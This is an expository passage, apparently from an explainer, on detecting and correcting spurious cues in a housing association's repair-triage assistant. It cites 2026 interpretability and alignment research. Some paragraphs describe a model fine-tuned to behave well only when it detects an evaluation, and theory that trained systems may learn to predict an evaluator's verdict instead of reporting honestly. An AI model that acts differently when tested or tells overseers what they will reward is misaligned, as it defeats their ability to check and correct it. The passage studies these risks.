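Some behaviours depend on few enough parts of a model to be tested quite precisely. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons (the individual units of a network) were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

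Erasing a cue can also do unrelated damage. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for the cues that BERT used, its accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell by about 15 points. This could mean that BERT depended heavily on those cues, or that the same directions carried other useful information. Erasing random directions gives a baseline for such damage. If erasing a cue doesn't change the network's answer at all, the network may hold a second copy of the cue.

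### Remove, down-weight or watch

Suppose the tests show that the assistant relies too much on the hour. Removing a cue is the best choice if it adds nothing in any situation the system must handle and can't be inferred from the other inputs. The hour meets neither condition, because it matters for boilers and can be inferred from tenants' greetings.

Matton and colleagues' method offers a way to down-weight the hour without retraining. It edits each message to show every possible value of the cue, then averages the model's answers:

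$$f(x)=\sum_{s} w_s\,M(x_s)$$

Here *x*<sub>s</sub> is the message edited to show cue value *s*, *w*<sub>s</sub> is the weight on that version of the message, and *M* is the model's probability for an answer.

Suppose the assistant gives a dripping tap an 84% chance of being urgent at night and 4% by day. Averaging the two estimates with equal weights gives 44%, whatever time the message arrived. That removes the effect of the hour but makes a dripping tap look far too serious. One can instead weight each estimate by the share of training messages about that fault that arrived at that time. If 1.2% of the messages about taps came at night, the result is 5%.

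Matton and colleagues prove that if only the link between cue and answer changes and the edits are perfect, these weights give the best predictor that is unaffected by that link. Under those conditions, equal weights rank cases just as well but can give wrong probabilities. Users of a finished model don't know the ideal weights, so the method estimates them from the probability the model assigns to each edited text.

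The table shows average results for the six models on reversed test sets. In the second task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the spurious cue. Ranking is the share of comparisons the model gets right, and calibration error is the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

| Method | Maths: ranking | Maths: calibration error | Biographies: ranking | Biographies: calibration error |
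|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.894 | 0.271 | 0.572 |
| Cue removed from the text | 0.659 | 0.312 | 0.919 | 0.079 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.153 | 0.913 | 0.176 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.930 | 0.051 |
| Model trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.132 | 0.938 | 0.067 |

Estimated weights did better than removal on every measure here, but these models had trained on the whole text. In models trained only to produce the answer, estimated weights ranked biographies worse than equal weights did (0.814 versus 0.945), because such training does little to teach a model how often each text occurs.

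Ravuru and Srivastava's results also favour down-weighting. A training method that discounts what the cues alone could predict raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs by 12.6 points. It lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by at most 1.2 points, while erasing the cues lowered it by about 15.

Sakib and colleagues' method corrects a model without anyone having to identify the cue. It checks which answer the model favours at an early layer and at the last one, then reinforces that preference, opposes it or leaves it alone depending on how it developed. The method fixed 17.7% of errors and broke 1.3% of correct answers. Applying it to every document instead of selected ones raised the share of correct positive diagnoses it broke from 0.1% to 6.4%. With selective correction, swapping the gender word still changed 38.0% of the hypertension diagnoses, down from 53.5%. The method is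 therefore useful when nobody knows the cue, but much of the model's reliance on the cue remains.

Keeping the cue and watching for change makes sense if the cue improves predictions now, staff soon learn the right answers, and mistakes in the meantime do little harm. In the old records, about 1% of night messages were routine, so staff who check 20 a week would expect to find a routine one every five weeks. If the app raises the share to 30%, they should find about six in the first week. Waiting that week would lead to a few unnecessary visits to dripping taps. Waiting would be much harder to justify if relying on the hour made the assistant miss gas leaks during the day.

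### Cues that nobody has thought of

Nobody can vary a cue they have not thought of, and the discovery tools solve only part of this problem. In the toxic comments, UNMASK found six of the eight groups of people that the dataset's creators had already labelled, but missed "male" and "female". It also can't find cues, such as topic or style, that a short piece of code can't express. On one set of answers used to test reward models, none of its 95 candidates passed the checks. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether that set contained no shortcuts or only shortcuts that the tool can't express.

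The test setting can be an overlooked cue. If all of the association's test messages come from an account called "test tenant", the assistant could learn to treat that account differently. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in other contexts. Because the model was trained to do this, the result shows only that such behaviour is possible. Santos-Grueiro argues that passing a finite set of tests narrows a system down to a class of systems that behave alike under those tests, but doesn't identify which one it is.

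The association can make its tests harder to recognise by editing real messages and mixing them in with ordinary ones. This helps only with signals the testers know about.

### Goals that agree on every test

Testers can't distinguish some goals by behaviour, even if they think of every cue. Suppose staff read each message and the engineer's report to supply the answers the assistant learns from. The assistant could learn to mark what is urgent, or to mark what staff would call urgent. Both goals lead to the same answers unless the staff are wrong, as they might be if a tenant mentions headaches and a yellow boiler flame and only the assistant recognises the signs of carbon monoxide.

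Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyse this problem formally. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. They call a training environment ambiguous between the intended goal *U* and another goal *Ũ* if the same policies are best for both in every training situation *σ*:

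$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every }\sigma\text{ used in training}$$

If training may produce any agent that performs optimally in those situations, it may produce one that pursues *Ũ* elsewhere, because training doesn't penalize that agent.

The paper then applies this to a system that learns from an evaluator's feedback. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the system may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest. This can happen whenever the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every optimal agent will predict the verdict, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than being right.

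The theorem's main assumption is that training has no bias between agents that perform equally well, but real training does. For example, CoinRun agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere, although other goals also fitted their training. The theorem therefore shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. Developers could benefit from these biases if they knew which goal the biases favour, but it isn't obvious whether truth or the staff's opinion is easier for a network to learn.

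Friedl and colleagues also assume that agents are optimal in every situation, which no real system is. Relaxing this assumption doesn't help much, because training that tolerates small losses allows even goals that conflict with the intended one in a few training cases, as it did with the mouse that went to the corner. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If the variables differ, developers may be unable to say what an honest answer would be.

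Developers have the most control over the ambiguity. The association could fit carbon monoxide alarms in some flats and use the readings to correct the staff's answers. One corrected answer is enough to make "what staff would call urgent" score worse than the intended goal. But the assistant could then learn to predict what the alarm would show, which differs from the truth whenever an alarm is faulty.

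### What individual neurons add

The theorem covers training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so information about its internals could in principle help. Researchers have long found individual neurons hard to interpret because many respond to apparently unrelated inputs, but those publishing in late 2026 are more optimistic.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if you count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a language model could use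 to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

That accuracy is less useful than it sounds for finding rare cases. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, only about 2% of the flagged passages will activate it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. The number of neurons to inspect also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a test of 23 open models, found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest,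 though a smaller share of its total.

For the housing association, the main benefit would be a new way to find cues. An auditor could list the neurons that push the assistant towards "urgent" and might discover one that responds to signs of night, even if nobody had suspected that the time of day mattered. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

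Such evidence may become more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain whole networks to monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

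The association could find a neuron for night and still not know whether the assistant should use it, because that depends on boilers and winters. A search for the strongest neurons could also miss an effect spread thinly over many of them. Separating the two goals would be harder still, because a neuron that responds to gas leaks would be active whether the assistant was tracking danger or the staff's opinion of danger. The auditor would need to find activity that represents the staff's opinion specifically, then show that switching it off changes the answers.
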